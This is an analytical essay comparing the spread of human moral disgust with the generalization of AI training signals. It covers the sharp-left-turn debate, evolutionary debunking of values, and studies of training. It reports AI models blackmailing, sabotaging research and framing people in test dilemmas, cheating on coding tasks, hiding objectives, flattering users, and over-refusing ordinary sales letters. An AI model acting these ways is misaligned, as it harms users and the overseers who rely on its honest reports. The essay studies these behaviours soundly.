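A reader of the essay objects that AI systems may be in a better position than Byrnes suggests. Language models can already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using what they have learned from human writing, and the reader thinks people also get much of their morality from culture. The reader points out that for most of history, people saw slaves suffer every day and felt little compassion for them. If that compassion eventually spread through argument and example, an AI system might be able to extend its values in the same way. But slavery lasted for thousands of years before that happened, so learning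 from culture does not guarantee that a bad value will be corrected soon.

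## Whether an extended signal is an error, and by whose standard

Whether an extension is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. The standard could be what natural selection favored the mechanism for, what a designer meant, what the agent endorses on reflection, or what is morally right. Writers who make the argument about training signals warn of targets that nobody intended, but many people are glad that disgust covers cruelty, which nobody intended either.

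### One case under four standards

Suppose a man leaves broken glass in a park because he wants dogs to suffer. No dog steps on it, but a woman who lives nearby finds out and feels disgusted with him. *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research* (Clark and Fessler, 2015) describes an experiment by Russell and Giner-Sorolla that makes her reaction plausible. In it, a person's desire to cause harm predicted disgust, whereas actual harm predicted anger. Psychologists dispute whether such disgust is the same feeling that rot produces, but for this example we can assume it is.

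If disgust evolved only to prevent infection, her disgust is a false alarm by the standard of selection. If Tybur and colleagues are right that moral disgust has its own function, her disgust is working as it should. But a new use isn't a defect just because it is new, just as using feathers to fly isn't an error even if they first evolved for warmth.

The standard of a designer's intention gives no verdict here, because natural selection doesn't intend anything.

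The woman would probably endorse her disgust on reflection, because it keeps her away from a dangerous man and makes her less likely to act like him. She might reconsider if she noticed that his children had begun to disgust her too.

Cruelty for its own sake is wrong on almost any moral theory, so her disgust has a deserving target by the moral standard. That leaves open whether anger would be a better response and whether she goes on to treat the man fairly. A person's considered judgment can also differ from the moral standard. A racist may think carefully about his disgust at another group, decide to keep it, and still be wrong.

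AI systems do have designers, and "unintended" usually refers to what those designers meant. The standards give different verdicts on different habits:

| Standard | Disgust at cruelty | Goblins in ChatGPT | Honesty that spreads from health advice to coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selection or the reward favored | Disputed | Favored under the Nerdy prompt only | Favored in health advice only |
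| What a designer meant | No designer | Not meant | Meant, if the developer wanted general honesty |
| What the agent endorses on reflection | Probably endorsed | Unclear | Unclear |
| What is morally right | Right target | Mostly harmless | Right |

The verdicts on reflection are unclear for AI because a model's opinion of its own habits comes from the same training as the habits.

A developer's intentions can be wrong too. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish the goal that developers specify, the goal they intend and the correct goal. With OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, the specified goal probably differed from the intended one, because the company didn't want flattery. But suppose a company deliberately trains a chatbot to talk lonely customers into spending more. If the company succeeds, the specified and intended goals match, but both are wrong.

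### The case against moral disgust

Some philosophers think disgust helps people recognize wrongdoing. In 1997 the bioethicist Leon Kass called disgust "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" and used it to argue against cloning. The philosophers Daniel Kelly and Martha Nussbaum reject this view for different reasons.

Kelly accepts that people co-opted disgust for morality, but he argues that the features that help it prevent infection make it bad at judging people. Plakias (2017), in *The response model of moral disgust*, summarizes two of these features. Disgust favors false alarms, and it treats whatever has touched a disgusting thing as contaminated. This makes sense for germs, which are invisible and spread by contact, but a thief's brother doesn't become a thief by living with him.

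The earlier rule for false alarms makes Kelly's point more precise. If an infection is far worse than a wasted meal, it makes sense to reject food once the chance of contamination reaches about 1%. But if shunning an innocent person does as much harm as trusting a guilty one, the threshold for shunning someone should be a 50% chance of guilt. Anyone who kept the 1% threshold for judging people would shun many who are innocent.

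Nussbaum relies more on history. People have described despised groups as vermin, filth and disease, and this language has encouraged discrimination and even genocide. She also thinks disgust involves "magical ideas of contamination" and an impossible wish to be free of one's animal nature. According to Clark and Fessler, she accepts a positive role for anger and guilt in moral and legal judgment, but not for disgust and shame. Kelly and Nicolae Morar hold that disgust is never an acceptable response to wrongdoing because it dehumanizes people.

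### Origin and present reliability

Plakias separates the objection that disgust evolved to protect us from parasites and poisons from the objection that it has led people to terrible judgments. The evolutionary objection is weak on its own, since a mechanism can work well for a purpose it didn't evolve for. It becomes stronger when Kelly adds that disgust is still triggered easily, but this is a claim about how disgust works now, which psychologists can test. Nussbaum's historical evidence would count against disgust even if it had evolved to detect wrongdoing.

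Plakias replies that the historical objection would also count against anger, pride and moral conviction, which have led to atrocities too but which few people want to give up. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects disgust merely because it has done harm, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks disgust does more harm or less good than anger.

The complaint that disgust is bad evidence also matters less if people rarely use it as evidence. Disgust had little or no effect on moral judgment in the experiments that induced it with smells and bitter drinks. Plakias points out that the sceptics' worry is pressing only if disgust influences judgments. But disgust could affect how people treat someone they have already condemned, and much of Nussbaum's case is about how people are treated.

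### Three defences of disgust

Clark and Fessler agree with the sceptics that disgust doesn't reveal moral facts, but they defend it as a way of enforcing norms, including good ones. Disgust once helped support American laws against interracial marriage, and today those laws provoke disgust themselves. Disgust has also helped campaigns against smoking. These examples show that disgust can serve good causes as well as bad ones, but they also confirm that people can't use it to determine which causes are good.

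The main advantage of showing disgust, on their account, is that it signals disapproval with less risk than anger does. A bystander who gets angry at a bully may end up in a fight, which is less likely if he looks disgusted and moves away. If enough people do this, they discover that they agree, and the bully can see that a large group may turn against him. The same process could help a crowd persecute an innocent family, so its value depends on the norm people are enforcing.

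Clark and Fessler also doubt that disgust is especially dehumanizing. In an experiment by Buckels and Trapnell, disgusted participants associated members of another group more strongly with animals, even though the researchers had formed the groups arbitrarily. But participants who had not been made to feel disgust showed some of the same bias, and the experiment compared disgust only with sadness, so it couldn't show whether anger would have had the same effect. Clark and Fessler cite then-unpublished work linking anger and fear to dehumanization as well.

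Plakias thinks disgust follows a moral judgment instead of producing it, and that its main use is to stop wrongdoing from spreading. People copy each other, so someone who sees others litter is more likely to litter too. Disgust discourages the person who feels it from joining in, punishes the offender, and warns onlookers not to do the same. On her account, disgust is fitting when an act breaks a norm the disgusted person endorses and others are likely to copy the act. She concludes that disgust at homosexuality is unfitting, because evidence suggests homosexuality doesn't spread through imitation.

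This answers Kelly's point about contagion, since bad behavior can spread even though it isn't a germ. But because punishment discourages imitation, it oddly implies that disgust at the man in the park would be less fitting in a town that reliably prosecutes cruelty than in one that ignores it, although his cruelty is the same in both. The norm also doesn't have to be good. If a segregationist is disgusted by interracial marriages, and such marriages become more common as people see others marry, his disgust seems to meet both conditions. Plakias can reply that a response may be fitting without being morally good, since she draws that distinction herself, but then her account doesn't settle whether moral disgust is right.

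Plakias's defence also conflicts with Clark and Fessler's. She thinks people can avoid dehumanizing others by directing disgust at acts, so that tax evasion may disgust someone without making the evader seem less than human. Clark and Fessler value disgust partly because it responds to character. They think that when someone apologizes for the same offence for the tenth time, it is reasonable to stop considering each excuse and judge the person. If disgust is naturally directed at people, Plakias's safeguard will be hard to use.

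Others defend disgust by arguing that people can train it. Scientific American's *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable* describes two findings they rely on. Medical students find touching corpses less disgusting after months of dissection, and new mothers become less disgusted by dirty diapers. But the students were still just as disgusted by touching the warm bodies of people who had just died, and the mothers' disgust fell most for their own babies' diapers. The article concludes that people can't do much to change what disgusts them, though they can learn to control their response, for example by deciding in advance, "If I see blood, I'll stay calm and relaxed."

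Such plans have reduced excessive disgust at things like bodily fluids, but according to the article, nobody has tested them on disgust at minorities. If they work there too, people could reject their disgust on reflection and stop acting on it while still feeling it.

### When developers want a response to spread

The distinction between origin and reliability applies to AI as well. A model that learned honesty from a narrow set of conversations isn't defective for being honest in others. Developers can't list every situation that calls for honesty, so they depend on the model to extend what it has learned. Harmful habits can also spread widely after narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports this even for reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded bad advice. So the spread alone doesn't show whether something has gone wrong.

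In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct spreads too. They trained two models with the same amount of computing. One received only standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with health conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. They then gave both models 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

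The model with the health conversations did better on 17 of the 19 tests, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin, and significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. On a test of cheating in impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 compared with 0.136, so it cheated less but still cheated a lot. Its gain on a general test of misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, was small enough to be chance.

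In another version, the researchers rewarded the same traits in many fields. That model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on three. It also kept more of its good behavior after the researchers fine-tuned it on unsafe medical answers, so persistence can also be desirable.

These results are strong evidence that rewarded conduct can spread from one subject area to another, although they come from a company testing its own models, partly with its own evaluations. The extension is smaller than disgust's extension from rot to betrayal, because truthfulness about medicine and truthfulness about code are the same trait in different settings. The researchers also chose the traits because they expected them to matter widely.

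A lesson may also generalize less than developers want. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's models from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime in fictional dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

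The researchers got about the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text from a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. By the developers' standard, Sonnet 4.5's fault was that its good conduct didn't extend far enough beyond its training examples.

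The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten the assistant's replies to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, so an ethical topic alone was not enough to make good conduct spread.

Smaller studies suggest that honesty can spread in a similar way. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to confess hidden objectives under questioning, even when told to conceal them.

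Developers can't easily predict where a lesson will spread. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examined how training a model on one value affects its behavior on others, using 66 values that developers want models to have. Some effects were unexpected. The model's internal activity when it applied the values predicted these effects significantly better than written descriptions of the values did. A model may therefore represent two values very differently even if they sound alike to a developer, or similarly even if they sound different.

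Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values the models were supposed to hold. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. This gives developers some control over how a lesson extends, but they still have to decide which values to put in the documents.

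### Evolutionary debunking and the values of AI

Dale and Saad argue that the evolution of human values is relevant to that choice. They begin with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

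Evolutionary debunking arguments start from two claims, that natural selection shaped a value and that selection favors reproduction, not moral truth. If both claims are right, people lose their justification for the value, though it could still be correct. Some philosophers use such arguments against particular values, such as favoring humans over other animals, while others use them against all moral values at once.

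These arguments matter for AI because developers often train systems on human judgments. Suppose people's distrust of outsiders evolved partly because outsiders could carry unfamiliar diseases. A reward model trained on judgments shaped by that distrust might give lower scores to answers that treat outsiders fairly. If the debunking argument succeeds, developers have a reason to correct those judgments before training on them.

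Dale and Saad think this reason remains even if developers only want AI to do what people prefer. People may prefer an AI that takes account of the best evidence, including evidence about where their own values came from. If developers combine many people's preferences, a debunking argument could also affect whose preferences they count. Even an argument that doesn't refute a value can matter, because it can reduce confidence in that value.

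A capable AI system might also encounter debunking arguments after its release and change its values in response. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could hide such arguments from it, since the premises are scattered throughout the text models learn from. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be dangerous too. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice came from tribal instincts might also reject the special importance of friends and family.

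They would rather have a system that changes its values too little than too much, as long as people can still correct it. They suggest, among other things, a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. An argument that misled one member would then be less likely to lead to a harmful act. They acknowledge that this would work poorly where delay is dangerous, as on a motorway.

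The most serious objection to debunking arguments is that if evolution discredits every moral value, it also discredits any value that developers might use to choose a replacement. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't solve this problem, because the judgment that it should do so would be just as suspect. Dale and Saad recognize the problem and consider debunking arguments against all values the least plausible kind.

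Narrower debunking arguments have a related difficulty. Natural selection surely shaped parents' love for their children at least as much as it shaped hostility to strangers. Most people would want an AI to respect parental love but not to share the hostility, so they must be using something other than evolutionary origin to tell the two apart. They are probably using their moral judgments about love and hostility. A defender of debunking would have to show that those judgments are more trustworthy than the values under attack.

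If moral truth depends on what people value, evolution's influence on moral beliefs may be no more troubling than custom's influence on table manners. Dale and Saad reply that particular values could still be mistaken. Suppose that what is right depends on what people would accept after informed reflection. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief on learning how it evolved, and the belief would then be mistaken by that standard.

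The debunking argument against moral disgust also depends on a history that psychologists dispute. If Rozin is right that culture extended disgust to wrongdoing, critics would need to show that this cultural process was unreliable, because the evolution of pathogen disgust wouldn't be enough to make their case.

A belief's origin matters most when there is no other way to check the belief. Someone who learns about the baobab pill can look up baobabs in a reference book. Developers who wonder whether a model's honesty has spread from health advice to coding can compare its claims about its code with what the code does. They have no comparable test for how much weight an AI should give to animal suffering, so the origin of human opinions about it is harder to disregard.

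## Where the comparison with evolution fails

Most of the dispute about evolution and AI concerns the first reading of the analogy, which compares natural selection with training as a whole. The second reading compares disgust with the reward signal and has different weaknesses, so an objection can refute one reading without refuting the other.

### The case for comparing selection with training

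Natural selection favors traits that help copies of an individual's genes spread, either through its own offspring or through relatives it helps. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. Selection shaped people for a very long time, yet hardly anyone tries to maximize it.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares treats human evolution as a warning about AI. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. Their descendants became clever enough to reason about genes, but they kept eating and mating for the same reasons, and they invented condoms. Soares expects that AI systems will at some point become capable of things far beyond their training, and that the good behavior their developers saw in training won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". Hubinger and colleagues had compared evolution with training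 in 2019, and Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Byrnes's review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that experience corrects false beliefs but nothing in the world corrects goals in the same way. A forager who thinks a poisonous mushroom is safe will learn otherwise by getting sick. But a goal that produces the right behavior in every training case can still produce the wrong behavior elsewhere.

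Disgust fits this account quite well. People didn't want the cockroach juice even though they knew it was safe. Failing to be disgusted by bribery doesn't make anyone ill, so people can't learn from illness where moral disgust should stop.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that selection and training work too differently for the comparison to show anything. He points out that selection acts on genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then learns for decades. When the person dies, much of what they learned is lost, and selection makes one small change to the mix of genes in the population. AI training instead adjusts the weights that produce the behavior, and developers keep the result.

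Pope argues that human abilities grew so suddenly because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost when people died. His rough estimate assumes that a brain changes itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one change. If each brain change carries as much information as one round of selection, and culture passes on only a ten-thousandth of that information, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as selection does. Developers already save what a network learns, so Pope sees no similar gain left for AI to make.

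That part of his argument is about ability, but his point about values matters more for disgust. Soares treats modern people as an old product of selection in new surroundings, much like the CoinRun agent after researchers moved the coin. Pope replies that people never stop training. Ancient and modern humans began with similar equipment but learned from different experiences, so he calls them different training runs. If a woman in Chicago finds cloning disgusting, her brain has been learning from the people around her all her life, with her innate signals active throughout. Her disgust is therefore a product of her training. The closest AI comparison to ancient and modern humans would be two models with the same code and different training data.

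Pope also argues that training gives developers better control than selection would, even if they don't know how a network works inside. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, while selection depends only on which individuals leave more descendants. But this control only helps if the training signal is right. For example, OpenAI's training increased the use of "goblin" because the reward favored it.

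According to Pope, a developer would have to do three strange things to repeat evolution's failure: build a learner whose own objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times as much optimization as the process that built it, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. The fact that its cars explode is no evidence that other companies' cars will.

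Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that understanding one episode in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every question about AI. He says that standard would rule out almost all arguments from comparable cases. A comment on his response defends an example involving clowns, in which two situations look alike but have completely different causes.

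Experiments in the game CoinRun have directly shown that a network can learn something other than what its developers intended, so evolution adds little evidence on that point. A comparison can still be worth testing when nobody knows the causes yet, as Franklin's guess about lightning was. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, counters that developers constantly succeed in training networks for specific tasks. The CoinRun results support this too, since training on more varied levels corrected the mistake.

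### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala argues that selection never optimized people for fitness. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait, and the favored traits keep changing.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and lets 36, 36 and 8 of them breed. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of its color genes, the pale gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark gene from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are

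$$\frac{5400}{120} = 45, \qquad \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5$$

The breeder was selecting for color, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was. In nature, the favored color can also change. Dark moths did better in English cities blackened by soot, and pale moths did better again once the air was cleaner.

A developer who trains a network to recognize pictures doesn't start rewarding mistakes halfway through. People also still want most of the things that natural selection made them want, including sex, children and their children's safety. Sotala therefore thinks evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that trained goals will last.

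Defenders of the comparison answer that the target moves in AI training too. A program that learns Go by playing itself needs new tactics as its opponent improves. Sotala replies that the reward still comes from winning. Defenders also point to sperm donation, which would let many men have far more children at little cost. As Byrnes says, if people explicitly wanted to spread their genes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate.

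Jacob Cannell takes a more optimistic view in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He argues that natural selection succeeded as measured by reproduction, because human intelligence has enormously increased the human population. If intelligent species usually stopped reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of their cities. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, since humans are the only species known to have built cities, and we couldn't look for ruins if we had died out.

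Sotala's argument has a limited effect on the case of disgust. People still avoid rot, so if selection favored avoiding it, they have kept the response that selection gave them. But the argument about training signals concerns the targets that disgust has gained since, such as bankers, and people can acquire these new aversions without losing the old one.

### Byrnes's story of a designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare the genome with the code developers write, a lifetime of learning with training, and an adult with the trained system. In this comparison, selection is at most like an automated search for good settings.

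He still thinks human history contains a warning, which he illustrates with a story about a demigod called Ev. She designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them pain so that they avoid injury, and a taste for sugar so that they eat well. After testing them in Africa, she leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, people who take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and people who care deeply about where Jupiter is in the sky.

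Byrnes says that whether Ev should be pleased is a stupid question, because several different goals could have led her to the same design. He argues that she would be surprised, even though she chose all the innate drives herself. Developers who choose a reward function might be surprised in the same way.

Disgust at bribery could be a side effect of evolved disgust, but only if learning or culture produced it. If Tybur and colleagues are right that moral disgust has its own evolved function, then natural selection favored it directly.

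One objection to the comparison is that developers won't be absent for 100,000 years, so they can test a system before release and monitor it afterward. Byrnes takes monitoring more seriously than testing, because tests can't cover ideas and technologies that the system hasn't come up with yet. In the comments on Pope's essay, he mentions AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games in days by playing itself. A system that could teach itself in every field might put itself in unfamiliar situations too quickly for people to keep up.

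Pope and Millidge are more hopeful, because knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Byrnes, for example, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is against making one. If a model can learn such preferences from people, they may guide it in situations where it is far more capable than its teachers. Byrnes accepts this for a model that is robustly motivated to follow those preferences, but he doubts that the motivation would survive repeated changes in how the model understands the world.

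The story of Ev is much closer to the second reading of the analogy than to the first. Ev supplies the reward signals, and most of the surprises come from what people learn and invent afterward.

### Innate signals compared with reward

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that brains and language models both get most of their abilities from learning to predict what comes next, and that a smaller amount of reinforcement learning directs those abilities. He warned that deep learning is very hard to understand by analogy, but he put human learning in the same category as deep learning, so his warning doesn't count much against this comparison. Disgust and reward still differ in important ways.

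Developers can inspect a reward and change it during training, as OpenAI did with the one that favored goblins. People are much less able to inspect or change their own innate signals. Human disgust is therefore a poor guide to how long a model's bad habit will last once developers have found its cause, though it is a better guide for habits nobody has noticed.

Language models have also learned human concepts before they receive any reward. Disgust has to work in a child who doesn't yet understand betrayal, which creates the access problem. A language model has read about many betrayals by the time a judge scores its first answer. If the judge marks down an answer that helps someone sell a friend's secret, training can act on a concept of betrayal the model already has. This makes abstract targets easier to reach, whether or not the developers intended them. A step like the one from rot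 to betrayal, which is remarkable in people, might therefore be easy for a language model.

Companies usually stop rewarding a model when they release it, while people's disgust continues to be reinforced throughout their lives. A man who is disgusted by cheats at 60 may have had decades of reinforcement from his family, his newspaper and his own reactions. People are therefore a better comparison for models still in training than for released ones. The contrast is less sharp across a series of models, because companies train new versions on users' ratings and on the answers of older versions.

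A single update to a model can change many behaviors. Fine-tuning on insecure code altered what models said about money and gender, whereas a chemotherapy patient who develops an aversion to a food doesn't also become less honest. Brains also use the same concepts in many situations, so this is probably a difference of degree. It suggests that trained responses could spread further in a model than disgust does in a person. Corrections can spread too. Training on good health advice removed most of the misalignment caused by insecure code.

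Finally, moral disgust may have lasted because it was useful. Suppose disgust becomes attached to 100 new kinds of act in various communities, and only five of these attachments help the people who have them. After many generations, perhaps only those five are left. A psychologist who studied them would conclude that disgust rarely gains new targets, and that when it does, the result is useful and permanent. But an accidental habit in a model can survive training without being useful, as long as it doesn't lower the reward, so a model that picked up 100 such habits might keep them all.

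This difference weakens the analogy in two ways. Developers who reason from moral disgust may expect too few unintended targets, because the useless ones are no longer visible. And if disgust at cheats lasted because people benefited from condemning them, its long history can't be used to predict how long a habit will last when it benefits nobody.

### Disgust learned from human text

Language models learn from text in which people call corruption rotten, politicians slimy and traitors sickening. A model that learns to predict such text will associate wrongdoing with filth before it receives any reward. If it then judges a betrayal more harshly when the story mentions spoiled meat, it may have copied that association from people, so its judgment may not be a separate case of a signal spreading from rot to wrongdoing.

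A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *t* be the chance that human text alone would give a model the pattern. Let *s* be the chance that a spreading training signal would give it the pattern independently, if signals do spread in this way. Finding the pattern then favors the idea that signals spread by a factor of

$$\frac{t + (1-t)s}{t}$$

If *s* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.9, the factor is about 1.06, so the finding provides almost no evidence. If *t* is 0.1, the factor is 5.5. Experiments therefore provide stronger evidence when a model wouldn't have learned the habit from human writing. The CoinRun agents weren't trained on text, so their preference for the right-hand wall can't have come from it.

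Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a model before and after reinforcement learning. If it already links betrayal with filth after pretraining, reward didn't create the link. They could also use reward to teach a model an aversion to an invented category that no writer has condemned, and see what else it begins to avoid.

Inherited disgust could still do harm. For example, a model might learn from old newspapers to associate an ethnic group with vermin. But the model would have accurately learned a human prejudice, and changing the reward for some other task would not affect it.

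### Whether irrelevant context shifts a model's judgments

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran something close to an AI version of the foul-smell experiments. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, and inserted them ahead of unrelated moral questions. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might really excuse someone from their duties.

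One set of questions asked the model to choose between two actions. In 687 of these scenarios the right choice was fairly clear, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. For pairs in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, the researchers measured

$$\frac{p_{\text{follow}}}{p_{\text{follow}} + p_{\text{break}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to that choice. They asked each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows the averages for the clear scenarios when the researchers used stories.

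| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.55% | 98.07% | 97.91% | 95.81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.20% | 74.69% | 75.71% | 66.51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.98% | 99.05% | 98.79% | 86.09% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.82% | 99.71% | 99.64% | 98.75% |

The study's headline figure, a shift of more than 30%, comes from Llama. In the table, Llama's score falls by 29.7 percentage points after an unpleasant story, but also by 20.5 points after a neutral one, such as an account of someone brushing out a hairdo. Only the remaining 9.2 points can be due to the unpleasantness. Qwen gives the clearest evidence of an emotional effect, with a gap of 12.7 points between neutral and unpleasant stories. The same gap is 2.1 points for Gemma and 0.9 for GPT-4.1. Pictures have smaller effects than stories, with a gap of at most about 1.6 points.

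The researchers also asked the models whether 500 everyday actions were wrong. Qwen's average probability of answering "It's wrong" was 16.91% after a neutral story and 33.12% after an unpleasant one, and Gemma's rose from 34.98% to 50.23%. GPT-4.1's fell slightly, from 35.48% to 32.82%. The results were less consistent on 250 longer disputes from an internet forum. Qwen's average probability of blaming only the person who had posted the dispute fell from 22.08% after neutral stories to 12.37% after unpleasant ones, and it more often blamed the other party.

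Shaw and colleagues' study can't show that disgust has any special effect, because they didn't analyze disgusting items separately from other unpleasant ones. The disgusting items included a picture of garbage and a story in which a drunk man who smells of urine and old sweat grabs the reader's sleeve and spits as he talks. The drunk man is also frightening, which makes the effect of disgust harder to isolate. A better test would compare disgusting stories with sad or frightening ones of equal length and unpleasantness.

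The models tended to choose worse actions while often judging other people more harshly. This pattern also fits poorly with the comparison to moral disgust. If the stories had worked by making the models condemn wrongdoing more strongly, the models should have been less willing to do wrong themselves.

Human text plausibly explains both. Stories often use a bad experience to excuse bad behavior, and Shaw and colleagues suggest that models learn this in pretraining. When Qwen was allowed to reason before answering, its reasoning covered how an untidy roommate might have affected the user's decision and included the words "maybe the user is in a bad mood". It seems to have predicted what an irritated person would do. Reasoning reduced the effect of the stories but didn't remove it, and telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

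Shaw and colleagues compare the harsher verdicts with reports that disgusting stimuli reduce people's approval of gay marriage. But Landy and Goodwin found that incidental disgust has little or no effect on moral judgments. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but the models may have learned a common belief about bad moods that fits fictional characters better than it fits people in experiments.

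### What the two readings predict

The second reading holds up better, because reinforcement learning and conditioning both reinforce whatever accompanied the signal. Developers can also test its predictions. Suppose a company rewards a model for refusing to write scam emails, and the model begins to refuse to write ordinary sales letters. If the comparison with learned disgust is right, the model should refuse most often when a letter shares features with the scams, such as an urgent deadline or a request for payment. The refusals should last if further training contains no sales letters, and become less common if the company adds some and rewards the model for writing good ones.

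The first reading predicts only that the model may not have learned what the company wanted, so it doesn't help the company work out which letters the model will refuse. It is more useful for thinking about future systems that keep learning with little supervision, where evolution's surprises are a reason for caution. Even for those systems, it doesn't show how likely a bad surprise is.

Neither reading lets us predict how far the refusals will spread. Moral disgust seems to show that a signal can generalize very broadly, but in some cases people may be using the word "disgust" only as a metaphor, and selection or culture may have favored the rest of the spread because it was useful. To find out whether a model that avoids scams will also become reluctant to discuss taxes, the company would have to test it with questions about taxes.
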